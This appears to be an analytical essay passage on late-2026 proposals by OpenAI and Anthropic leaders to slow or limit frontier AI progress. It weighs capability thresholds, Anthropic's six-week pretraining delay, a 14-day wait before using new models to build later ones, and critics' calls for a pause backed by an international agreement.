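By the end of November 2026, the heads of both companies were calling for slower or more limited progress. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

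They backed perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed the week before, as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

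A threshold proposal can be worth making before anyone has agreed on the numbers. Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which tracks the danger more closely than a score for predicting text does. But missing numbers matter more in a threshold meant to prompt action than in a definition. Anthropic and OpenAI both put off defining their highest levels, then had to define them under pressure.

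Perplexity alone would also be a poor limit because it misses the gains from later training. A company could stay within the limit while its model exceeded the level of danger the limit was meant to prevent. A limit "relative to people" also requires a way to measure people on the same scale.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

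The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect can be this small because a company that postpones a training run can keep doing research on a smaller scale, and may start the run with better methods. Six weeks can therefore be a big sacrifice for Anthropic and still give everyone else very little extra time. The estimate covers only the training delay, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

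Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This rule avoids the ambiguity of a capability threshold, because the company only has to know that it has a new model. If all progress depended on the newest model, the wait would lengthen a 90-day generation by about 16 percent, but it would double one that AI had shortened to 14 days. Even a short wait would rule out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion that Ord describes if every leading company observed it, because no generation could be shorter than the wait. It would not stop AI from reaching a dangerous level more slowly.

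Amodei also wants legislation. His principles, as listed in the section headings of Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. This kind of pacing still needs a threshold, and someone has to be able to tell when a model is about to cross it.

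Lifland and his colleagues think Amodei's plans are a step in the right direction but fall far short. They expect that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also an if-then commitment, but its condition is a change in Anthropic's beliefs, which outsiders can't test.
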